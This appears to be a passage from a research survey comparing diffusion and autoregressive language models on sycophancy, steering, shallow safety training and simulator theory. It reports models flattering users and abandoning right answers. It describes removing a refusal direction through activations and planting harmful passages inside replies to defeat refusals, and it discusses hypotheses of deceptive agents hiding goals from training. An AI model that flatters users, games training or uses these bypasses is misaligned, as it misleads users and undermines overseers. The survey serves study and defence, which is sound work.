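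### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Much better evidence arrived in November 2026. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, OLMo 3 has 7 billion, and Tülu 3 has 8 billion and started from the base version of Llama 3.1. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy, and 50% is neutral on the opinion test:

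| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
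| Giving up a right answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The opinion questions came from the same collection that Perez and colleagues used. On the questions about language research, the three base models agreed with the user 67% to 78% of the time, well above OpenAI's older models. A base model can thus agree with users much more often than chance, without special fine-tuning. One possible reason is that newer training text contains more conversations with chatbots. Tice and colleagues showed that adding documents about AI to the training text can affect a model's behaviour.

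Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Its average effect across all nine was almost zero. The largest increase late in training was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can check. This is surprising because that kind of training doesn't reward approval.

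These results weaken the view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, but human preferences could still have influenced the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had been through preference training, wrote a sizeable portion of the instruction-tuning examples. The open models may have learned to flatter by imitating those examples.

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular datasets by measuring how strongly each example activated a direction associated with agreeing with users. Instruction-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. But this evidence is weak. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths word problems about people such as a "Mr. Johnson", with no user opinion to agree with. The direction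 seems to respond to personal or friendly writing as well as to sycophancy.

### Why the pushback results go the other way

Instruction tuning made all three models less likely to give up a right answer overall, but the decline came entirely from maths:

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, instruction-tuned | Medicine, base | Medicine, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
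| OLMo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

A model can check a sum by working through it again, which is much harder with a medical fact. That may be why instruction tuning helped only with maths. The mix of questions exaggerates the overall decline in two of the models. The test includes only answers that were right at first, and after instruction tuning a larger share of those answers came from maths. Weighting the two subjects equally would reduce the decline from 12.5 points to about four for SmolLM3, and from eight to about four for Tülu 3.

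The prompts may also have inflated the base models' scores. In half the cases, the user objected after the model answered, and the base model's prompt then ended with "Revised Answer:", which normally introduces a different answer in a document. Consistent with this, the base models also readily changed wrong maths answers. When the user supplied the right answer, SmolLM3's base model corrected 84% of its wrong maths answers, compared with 48% after instruction tuning. It seems to have adopted whatever answer came last, so its changes are poor evidence of deference.

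Scores on the self-image test depend heavily on which replies researchers count. Base models often produced repetitive or irrelevant text, which a judge would rarely describe as sympathetic. When Yang and colleagues kept only coherent, relevant replies, the share of the OLMo 3 base model's replies to advice questions that validated the user's feelings rose from 26% to 47%. The instruction-tuned version stayed at 84%, so filtering cut the apparent effect of instruction tuning from 57 percentage points to 37. The filter kept only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies, depending on the model and dataset, and the remaining replies may not be typical.

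The format of the answer can matter even more. Yang and colleagues asked the models for a one-word verdict on people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. OLMo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of them and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%, because each gave nearly the same verdict whatever the story. On the opinion questions, OLMo 3's base model gave the agreeable option an average probability of 80% when it chose a letter after seeing five worked examples. The final model, prompted in its usual chat format, also gave it 80%. When the models answered in their own words, the base model scored 71.6% and the final model scored 93.5%.

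Despite these problems, the opinion results suggest that models acquire much of this tendency from pretraining and instruction tuning. Both stages use cross-entropy on text, so a masked diffusion model could plausibly acquire it in the same way. But all three model families are autoregressive, so the study can't show whether another objective would change the result.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same sycophancy test on diffusion and autoregressive language models. Researchers could make a quick first attempt with public models. Multiple-choice opinion questions need only one letter as an answer, so a diffusion model can fill a single blank while an autoregressive model predicts the next token, which removes most of the sampler's effect. Researchers could give each base model the same question after two biographies, one of a person who supports a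 claim and one of a person who opposes it, and measure how much the probability of "agree" changes. They would also need to swap the order of the options, because base models can strongly favour one letter.

LLaDA and Llama 3 would be the most informative public pair, since LLaDA was trained from scratch. Dream was converted from Qwen2.5 and is especially likely to have kept its tendencies. *Dream 7B* (2025) explains that the converted model still uses the activations at each position to predict the next token, as autoregressive models do, to avoid disrupting what the original model had learned. The models that Bie and colleagues converted, with up to 100 billion parameters, would allow a test at larger scale, but they are also likely to have kept the tendencies of the original models.

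A proper test would train both kinds of model from scratch on the same text, with the same post-training and several random seeds. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built their own autoregressive models for comparison with LLaDA, and researchers could do the same for sycophancy:

1. Test both models after each stage of training.
2. Use questions on which both models are equally confident before the user gives an opinion.
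3. Measure all three kinds of sycophancy, along with how often each model accepts a correction backed by good evidence.
4. Have the diffusion model write its longer replies both with its normal sampler and from left to right, one token at a time, to isolate the sampler's effect.

Detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two rates near 75% would take about 1,200 questions per model. A difference already present in the base models' one-letter answers would point to the objective or its attention pattern as the cause. A difference that appeared only after preference training would suggest that the two kinds of model respond differently to the same feedback.

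Diffusion models might concede less than autoregressive models, but nobody has tested this. An autoregressive model that begins a reply with "You're right" can't delete those words, whereas a model that could revise its opening might remove the concession after working out the answer. LLaDA would be a poor choice for a test because it can't revise its words and, as Guo and Tan found, writes mostly from left to right. DiffusionGemma would be a better candidate because it can revise its words.

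### Encoders and embedding models

Masked language models such as BERT are encoders, which people mostly use to classify or score text. Researchers could test whether a user's opinion affects how one fills in a blank, but these models don't normally hold conversations in which they could flatter someone or back down. Sycophancy is most relevant to encoders that score other models' replies.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, which score possible replies during post-training. One was built on DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, and the others on autoregressive models. The team chose questions that each reward model scored correctly by itself, then added a suggestion from the user:

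| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa followed wrong suggestions most often, but it followed right ones about equally often. It probably had little reliable knowledge to abandon, and some of its original correct scores may have been due to chance. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of excessive agreement, because it was almost perfect when the user was right but still supported most of the user's mistakes. DeBERTa is also older than the other models and had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of masking. All five models learned their scoring from preference data, which could have taught them to favour agreement whatever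 their original objective.

For contrastive training, the closest equivalent to sycophancy is a search engine that favours pages that match the searcher's views. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested five embedding models on 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories, each pairing a left-leaning question with a right-leaning one. The collection had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. All five models tended to return articles that matched the leaning of the question.

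BM25, an older method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, showed the same bias, about twice as large as that of the four open embedding models. Contrastive training therefore isn't necessary for this pattern. But the embedding models responded to more than shared words. On real questions from Reddit, the bias disappeared for BM25 but remained for the embedding models when Tang and colleagues counted all the results instead of only the relevant ones.

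## Steerability

A model is steerable to the extent that an intervention can reliably change one of its tendencies, such as flattering users, without changing the rest of its behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues came close to this when they weakened one form of sycophancy through the model's activations, with little effect on other forms. Ma and colleagues trained a model to hold its ground, but it also began to ignore good evidence.

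### Five ways to steer a model

Developers can write a prompt, fix part of the output in advance, adjust the model's probabilities while it generates (guidance), change its activations, or train it further. The training objective affects what each method can easily do:

| Method | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model | Contrastive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text before the reply | Text before, after or between the blanks | The query that it compares candidates with |
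| Fixed output | The opening words | Words at any position | A shortlist of candidates |
| Guidance | Adjusts one next token at a time | Adjusts every blank at every step | Supplies scores that can guide another model |
| Activations | A change at each token | A change across the whole text at each step | A change to the embedding |
| Further training | Predicts each word of a reply from the words before it | Fills random gaps in a reply | Matches new pairs |

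Suppose a clinic wants its appointment letters to end with a set sentence about parking. An autoregressive model naturally conditions on a prefix, so a fixed opening would be easy. A fixed ending is harder, because the model has to find a middle that leads up to it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{middle} \mid \text{start}, \text{end}) \propto p(\text{middle} \mid \text{start})\, p(\text{end} \mid \text{start}, \text{middle})$$

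The model can calculate both factors for any middle, but finding a good middle may take many drafts. If one draft in 1,000 leads into the parking sentence, the clinic would need about 1,000 drafts per letter. A masked diffusion model can treat the ending as visible text, because its training included predicting hidden words from the words to their right. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists this among the main advantages of text diffusion, along with the ability to revise the whole text.

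The practical advantage is smaller than this suggests. The clinic could put the parking sentence in the prompt and ask an autoregressive model to end with it. Developers can also train autoregressive models to fill gaps by moving the end of a training text to the front. Diffusion models also don't follow every instruction about position. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) reports that LLaDA couldn't begin a given phrase at a particular word of its reply when the prompt asked it to, so the phrase has to be in place before generation starts.

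Each additional way to condition a model is useful to people who want to misuse it as well as to its developers.

### Guidance as a formula

Guidance adds a score for the wanted property to the model's own log-probability. If $x$ is a text, $a$ is the property and $w$ is the weight, then

$$\log p_w(x) = \log p(x) + w \log p(a \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The term $p(a \mid x)$ usually comes from a classifier. By Bayes' rule, a weight of 1 gives $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of texts that have the property. Weights above 1 exaggerate the property.

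For example, a model is completing a restaurant review that begins "The food was". It gives "fine" a probability of 60%, "great" 30% and "dreadful" 10%. A classifier estimates that the finished review will be positive 50%, 90% and 5% of the time, respectively. Guidance towards positive reviews then has this effect:

| Weight | fine | great | dreadful | Reviews that turn out positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
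| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 58% |
| 1 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 68% |
| 3 | 26% | 74% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 90% |

At a weight of 10, nearly every review calls the food "great", although the model originally gave "fine" twice the probability. The formula itself increases control but makes the text less natural and less varied, whatever the training objective.

The sampler applies the formula to unfinished text, so the classifier must estimate how the text will turn out. The classifier gets only the beginning of the text from an autoregressive model, and a text with gaps from a diffusion model. Both kinds of model would produce the same distribution of texts if they had learned perfectly, the classifier were perfect, the weight were 1 and the sampler generated one token at a time. If diffusion models are easier to guide, the reason must be imperfect learning, imperfect classifiers or the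 sampler.

Developers can also do without a classifier. Bayes' rule turns $\log p(a \mid x)$ into $\log p(x \mid a) - \log p(x)$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\log p_w(x) = w \log p(x \mid a) + (1 - w) \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

In classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the same network with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that developers usually prepare a diffusion model for this by randomly leaving out the instruction during training. An autoregressive model can be guided in the same way, but it must run twice per token.

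A contrastive model can't generate text, but it can supply the missing score. If the property $a$ is the query and the text $x$ is the candidate, the model's ideal score is $\log p(x \mid a) - \log p(x)$ plus a term that depends only on the query. This equals $\log p(a \mid x)$ plus an amount that is the same for every text, so a perfect contrastive score would guide the generator exactly as $\log p(a \mid x)$ would. The generator's $\log p(x)$ adds the overall text frequencies that contrastive training leaves out.

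A contrastive model trained on finished texts may give unreliable scores to half-finished ones. Developers can avoid this by generating several complete candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, but ranking can only choose from what the generator produces. If 1% of its texts have the desired property, 100 candidates will include at least one such text only 63% of the time.

### Control and fluency

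Kuleshov and colleagues report that when outputs look equally natural, discrete diffusion models produce the wanted property more often than autoregressive models. They attribute this to the diffusion models' ability to keep making changes across the whole sequence. Models that replace tokens with random ones, such as DiffusionGemma, are easier to guide than plain masked models because they can revise any token as guidance continues.

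One of their main examples is molecule design, and they note that biological sequences have less left-to-right structure than language. The advantage may therefore be smaller for ordinary prose, where that structure helps autoregressive models.

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) tested guidance on prose with a hybrid model, which uses diffusion to plan a continuation and then writes it autoregressively. A small classifier guided the plan towards negative sentiment or away from toxic language. At the same level of control, the hybrid's text was more fluent than that of DExperts, a method that steers an autoregressive model using other models fine-tuned for the purpose. Because the hybrid uses both kinds of generation, this is evidence for guiding a plan rather than for diffusion training as a whole.

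Strict formats are a harder test of steerability. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) guided a continuous text diffusion model towards valid JSON, a common data format. Raising the guidance weight from 1.0 to 2.5 increased the share of valid outputs from 30.4% to 68.4% without making them less fluent. With an autoregressive model, software can make invalid outputs rare by blocking every next token that would break the format.

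These studies measure fluency by how well another language model predicts the text. Formulaic text is easy to predict, so strong guidance can make writing duller and still improve its fluency score. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* partly guards against this by also counting how many different three-word phrases appear in each set of continuations.

A constant weight may also be the wrong choice for diffusion. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust LLaDA's guidance weight during generation, rewarding only the finished text. The tasks were to include given keywords, change a sentence's sentiment and rewrite a sentence to a given length. The learned schedules balanced control and quality better than any fixed weight tested, and each task led to a different schedule.

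### Steering through activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights or its prompt. To make writing more formal, for example, researchers could run a model on formal and informal texts and average the activations for each group. If the averages are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the steering direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations should make the writing more formal. Researchers can also remove whatever part of an activation $h$ lies along this direction:

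$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (December 2025), Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues tested this method on refusal in three diffusion assistants. They found the refusal direction by running each model once on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, without generating any replies. They then removed the direction at every layer, position and denoising step while the model wrote. The two LLaDA models refused far fewer harmful requests as a result. The third model, MMaDA, had refused less often to begin with and changed less.

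When limited to certain denoising steps, the intervention had the most effect at the start. Changing the prompt's activations had more effect than changing the reply's, and changes to the middle and later layers had more effect than changes to the early ones.

LLaDA differs most clearly from autoregressive models in where researchers can find the direction. In a chat, special tokens mark the beginning and end of the user's request. In autoregressive models, causal attention prevents the tokens before the request from containing any information about it, so researchers normally use the tokens after it. In LLaDA, directions from before the request worked about as well as those from after it. This results from full attention, not from the masked diffusion loss itself. Shnaidman and colleagues also relied on earlier work for this comparison and did not steer a matched autoregressive model.

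A direction found using English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, and vice versa, but LLaDA's direction had no effect on Llama 3. The team's conclusion that representations of safety depend on the architecture doesn't follow, because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently even when they share an architecture. A direction from one autoregressive model would probably fail in another too, unless researchers first worked out how the two models' activations correspond.

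### When a trait takes shape

Activation steering in a diffusion model also involves choosing when to steer. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied this in *Steering Without Breaking* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They looked for features that track topic, sentiment and style, then recorded when those features appeared during generation.

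In MDLM, a small masked diffusion model, half of the topic signal appeared within the first 2% of the denoising process, and half of the sentiment signal within the first 23%. Topic developed more gradually in LLaDA. In Dream, all three traits appeared only in the last quarter, which the team attributes to the model's autoregressive starting weights.

Steering at every step therefore wastes effort, and it can damage the text at steps where the trait is already settled. The team proves that, for the same total disturbance to the text, the best schedule changes the trait at least as much as constant steering. If steering disturbs the text equally at every step, the best schedule is more effective by a factor of

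$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{\text{average of } s_t^2}}{\text{average of } s_t}$$

where $s_t$ is how strongly the trait responds at step $t$. The factor is 1 when the trait responds equally throughout, and it grows as the response becomes more concentrated. In MDLM, 71% of the topic signal appeared in the first eighth of the process. If the response follows the same pattern, with the rest spread evenly, $\rho$ is about 2, so good timing would double the effect. The formula assumes small interventions and known values of $s_t$, which the team had to estimate from the features. In tests on seven steering tasks, its schedule did give a better balance of control and quality than constant steering.

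The study also compares two losses on the same architecture and data, which is rare. MDLM uses the masked diffusion loss, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts. SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many features as MDLM, and formality over 2.2 times as many. The features of MDLM and SEDD had an average similarity of only 0.08, compared with 0.23 for MDLM and Dream, a much larger model that also uses a masked diffusion loss. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the architecture. Their result is suggestive, but a second copy of MDLM trained with a different random seed would show how much two models differ when the loss is the same.

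Steering and further training may be more alike than they seem. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) argues that, in image models, reinforcement learning has much the same effect as adding fixed vectors to the activations. It uses one set of vectors for the early steps, which determine the layout, and another for the late steps, which refine the details. For one version of Stable Diffusion, the vectors contain fewer than 300,000 numbers in total.

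### Why safety training can be shallow

Developers usually train assistants to decline harmful requests by showing them examples of refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that this training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its reply. They called this shallow safety alignment. A model with this weakness refuses reliably when it writes its own opening, but may continue a harmful reply if someone else has written the opening.

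A simple explanation comes from the loss. Cross-entropy training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, so $1 - p$ is 0.95. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model gives a high probability to a word like "can't". If that probability is 98%, $1 - p$ is only 0.02. Training therefore changes how the model starts a refusal much more than how it continues one.

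In June 2026, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this explanation into a theorem. They call a base model autoregressively consistent if, after some position $t_c$, it is almost certain of each next token in the training replies:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the reply, which may be a refusal or a harmful answer. If this holds for a very small $\varepsilon$, later tokens contribute at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the gradient. The result covers instruction tuning and a common form of preference training. By induction, the later predictions then stay close to those of the base model throughout training.

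The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model's predictions change smoothly with its weights and that training can move the weights only a limited distance in total. That limit alone would restrict how much any prediction could change, early or late.

The near-certainty assumption is also far from what Lyu and colleagues measured. They tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the key bound in the proof holds for any model, so it gives no information specific to later tokens. Lyu and colleagues accordingly describe their measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. The mechanism could still be real, because an average of 0.5 can come from many near-certain tokens mixed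 with some very uncertain ones.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. If models tend to continue whatever is already there, a reply should be able to go wrong in the middle as well as at the start. The team placed short harmful passages partway through refusals, and two autoregressive assistants continued with harmful text more than 75% of the time. They then gave Llama 2 three kinds of further training and tested it with passages of 50 tokens:

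| Further training | Harmful replies, passage at the start | Harmful replies, passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovering from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovering at any position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training the model to recover at the start helped in both tests, but training it to recover anywhere worked much better on passages in the middle. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

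### Diffusion models have the same weakness

Autoregressive consistency doesn't seem to require next-token prediction, despite its name. A masked diffusion model also trains on cross-entropy and also becomes more certain as more of a text is visible. Perfect learners under the two objectives would be equally likely to continue a harmful passage.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, found that LLaDA's safety training is shallow. They filled in harmful replies to 150 requests and compared the predictions of LLaDA's base and assistant versions at each step. The predictions differed greatly in the first few steps and then became much more alike, whether the team filled the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. The random order is the most informative because it separates the number of visible words from their position. Since LLaDA was trained from scratch, shallow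 safety training can't depend on next-token prediction.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) distinguished where a word appears in a reply from when the model predicts it. When LLaDA and Dream refused a request, "sorry" and "can't" typically became the leading predictions within the first 8% of denoising steps. The researchers also fixed a refusal phrase in the reply before generation began. LLaDA's base model gave harmful replies to 86% of requests without the phrase, 8% with the phrase at the start and 42% with it three quarters of the way through. Text fixed early in generation therefore affects the rest of the reply from any position, but most strongly from the start.

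By contrast, Xie and colleagues had found that LLaDA was more likely to produce a harmful reply when they fixed a phrase in the middle of the reply than when they fixed one at the start. However, they used an agreement at the start and part of a set of instructions in the middle, so the wording could explain the result. Wang and colleagues ran a better test of position because they used the same phrases everywhere. But their phrases were typical openings, and may have had less influence in the middle because they looked out of place there.

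### Safety training for any position and any step

A2D trains a diffusion model on harmful replies with random words hidden. The model learns to put an end-of-text token in every blank instead of restoring the hidden words. When the reply is safe, it learns to fill the blanks normally. The share of hidden words varies from almost none to all, so the model is trained to stop at every stage of generation.

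The team tested A2D against five kinds of attack and compared it with three other forms of further training. These are the average shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No further training | Refusal examples | Safe, helpful examples | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 59.3% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 60.1% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 59.2% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

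A2D helped most against an attack designed for diffusion models, reducing the attack's success rate from more than 80% to between 0% and 3.5%. It also remained effective when the sampler filled the blanks in different orders. Across five orders and three attacks, no success rate exceeded 22.5%, compared with a maximum of 87.5% without A2D. When Dream wrote from right to left, it often produced only end-of-text tokens, even without A2D. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to the autoregressive model Dream came from.

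The safety method A2D caused no refusals on a standard set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On 70 longer prompts of this kind, the share answered after A2D fell from 56% to 47% for LLaDA, rose from 46% to 54% for LLaDA 1.5, and stayed near 13% for Dream. Scores on general knowledge, maths and coding changed little.

Xie and colleagues' method, MOSA, uses reinforcement learning to train LLaDA to place a refusal and an end-of-text token in the middle of its reply, between the 20th and 60th tokens, when a request is harmful. The reply should then stop early even if it doesn't open with a refusal. For comparison, they trained a second version in the same way but rewarded refusals at the start. Eight attacks on one benchmark succeeded 65% to 80% of the time against the original model, 22% to 36% against the version trained to refuse at the start, and 4% to 14% against the MOSA version.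 The MOSA version's scores on maths, knowledge and coding fell by no more than 2.4 points.

MOSA was weakest against requests that hid their purpose in a story or metaphor. The team suspects that MOSA's 3,000 training questions included too few of these. Training a model to refuse at a particular position can't help much if the model doesn't recognise that the request is harmful.

Wang and colleagues' method needs no training. They found that in 98% of LLaDA's harmful replies, refusal words were briefly among the leading predictions, but the sampler made one permanent in only 4%. Their sampler keeps an early refusal word if the model favours it for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this reduced harmful replies from 29% to 23% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5% for Dream. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by at most half a point. The gains are modest, but they show that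 a model's tendency to refuse depends partly on its sampler.

Success rates from different papers are not comparable. Jeung and colleagues measured an 82% success rate for an attack on LLaDA, while Wang and colleagues measured 9% for the same attack with requests from the same benchmark. Differences in reply length and in how the teams judged harm could both contribute to the gap. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, and training that covers partly written replies does better in them.

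Such training works for both objectives. Llama 2, which uses next-token prediction, learned to recover from harmful text in the middle of a reply, and so did LLaDA and Dream, which use masked diffusion. Neither objective therefore makes shallow safety training inevitable. Recovery training is easier to set up with masked diffusion, because ordinary training already includes replies with gaps at any position, while the researchers had to construct the damaged replies for Llama 2. It is still unclear whether this advantage makes diffusion models safer, because no published study seems to have given matched autoregressive and diffusion models the same safety data and attacks.

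## Simulators and agents

An assistant with shallow safety training is likely to continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. One explanation is that the underlying model has no aim of its own and continues whatever text it receives. In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, built a general account of self-supervised models around this idea.

In this account, a language model resembles the laws of physics. The same laws govern a bank robber and the police officer chasing him, and they don't favour either. Similarly, the same weights can produce a thief's plan in one story and a detective's in the next. janus called the model a simulator, and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. The thesis amounts to the following argument:

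1. A predictive loss is lowest when the model gives each missing token its true probability in the data.
2. Training brings real models fairly close to this.
3. Repeated sampling from the predictions therefore produces a rollout, a stretch of text that could have come from the data.
4. The data describe people with many conflicting goals, and the loss rewards predicting all of them accurately, whether or not they succeed.
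5. Any goals in the output therefore belong to the simulated characters and not to the model.

In the simulator argument, the text is the state of the simulation, and the model supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes that rule. The network need not contain a miniature world and run it forward, though the word "simulator" can suggest that it does. Nor can a model always predict text by imitating the steps that produced it. Suppose a web page lists a scrambled password followed by the original. The writer started with the password and scrambled it, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right would have to unscramble it.

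### Imitating a player and playing to win

Suppose one chess network learns to predict the moves in grandmasters' games, and another learns by playing against itself and getting a reward for winning. Both play well and, in most games, seem to be trying to win.

A network trained to imitate grandmasters and a network trained to win will choose different moves in positions that grandmasters get wrong. Suppose the best move is a quiet retreat, but 70% of grandmasters take a pawn and lose. A perfect imitator also takes the pawn 70% of the time, which gives it an average prediction loss of 0.611 nats on this move. If it gave the retreat a probability of 99%, it would play better chess, but its prediction loss would rise to 3.23 nats. The network trained to win gains nothing by taking the pawn once it has found the retreat. If the training games list the players' ratings, the imitator will also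 play badly when it is given a beginner's rating.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred result. A model that imitates chess grandmasters may well reason about consequences, because predicting a grandmaster's move requires some idea of what it achieves. But the model selects moves in proportion to how often a grandmaster would play them, not for their results, and winning is a side effect of imitating people who usually want to win.

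### Does training produce a predictor?

A low loss can't show that a network is only a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several other things a well-trained language model could be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to minimise its loss, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only so that training won't change its real goal. All of these could do well on the training text and behave very differently elsewhere.

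They think a plain predictor is more likely than a deceptive agent because prediction is a simple goal. A network needs a detailed model of the world under any of these hypotheses. Once it has one, "predict the next token" takes little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A deceptive model would therefore save little by replacing the prediction goal with a simpler one. Pretraining also gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, which it would need to understand to deceive anyone.

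A predictor must also represent how its data were collected. Training on web pages from 2015 to 2022 doesn't determine what the model should expect from pages written later, or from a world where nobody collects pages. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a power-seeking goal might be a compact way to settle those expectations. Their argument is about which solutions training tends to find, and they offer no measurements. It should apply about equally to masked diffusion, since "recover the hidden words" is no harder to specify than "predict the next word".

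### Asking for a good ending

Autoregressive models fit janus's account most directly, because they are trained to predict what comes next and write by doing so repeatedly. If a masked diffusion model has learned well and fills one blank at a time, it also samples from the data distribution, so the characters it writes can have goals that the model lacks. A masked language model trained at a low fixed masking rate fits the account poorly, because it has had almost no practice writing from scratch.

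The comparison with physics is less natural for masked diffusion, because physics runs forwards and a diffusion model can start from the ending. Suppose Ann has a flight to catch. In the training stories, 20% of travellers take the train to the airport and 80% take the bus. The train gets 90% of its passengers there in time, and the bus 50%. A user fixes the ending "and she caught her flight" and leaves a blank for how Ann travelled. By Bayes' rule, a perfect learner fills it with "train" with probability

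$$p(\text{train} \mid \text{caught}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 31\%$$

The train has become more likely because of what it leads to, which is a weak form of planning. This only required the model to predict which stories end well, not to have a goal.

A maximiser would choose the train every time. The calibrated predictor still chooses the bus more often than not, because most travellers who caught their flights had in fact taken the bus. Developers can close the gap with a guidance weight:

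| Weight on catching the flight | Takes the train | Catches the flight, if Ann does as the text says |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 20% | 58% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 31% | 62% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| Maximiser | 100% | 90% |

At a weight of 10, the same predictor is almost indistinguishable from an agent whose goal is for Ann to catch her flight. An autoregressive model can produce similar results if the prompt states the outcome first, for example by introducing a story about how Ann caught her flight.

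Planning by this method can also go badly wrong. Suppose travellers check the traffic news, but the stories never mention it. On half of all days the roads are clear, everyone takes the bus, and 95% catch their flights. On the other days the roads are jammed and everyone takes the train, which gets 70% of passengers there in time whatever the traffic. If the user asks for a happy ending, the model writes that Ann takes the bus with a probability of 58%. But Ann hasn't seen the news. If a bus on jammed roads arrives in time only 10% of the time, her chance of catching her flight is 52.5% by bus and 70% by train. The model favours the worse option because it in effect treats the request for a happy ending as evidence that the roads are clear. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason why conditioning on a goal is not a reliable way to plan in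 general.

Hubinger and colleagues add that a user can only condition on what the model could observe, which for a language model means text. Text saying that Ann caught her flight may be true, or Ann may be lying to her boss. This limit becomes dangerous with more ambitious requests. If someone asks for a document containing a complete solution to a problem that no human could solve, the most probable author may be a powerful AI system, possibly a malicious one, and a good predictor would write what that system would write. They recommend asking for no more than the model can deliver, since asking for more makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer.

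The thesis as it stands does not cover contrastive models. They score pairs and generate nothing, so there is no rollout in which a character could appear. If software used their scores to choose actions that match a desired outcome, the combined system would pursue a goal, but that goal would come from whoever chose the outcome.

### When a model's own words count as evidence

Sampling works less well when part of the text comes from the world. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

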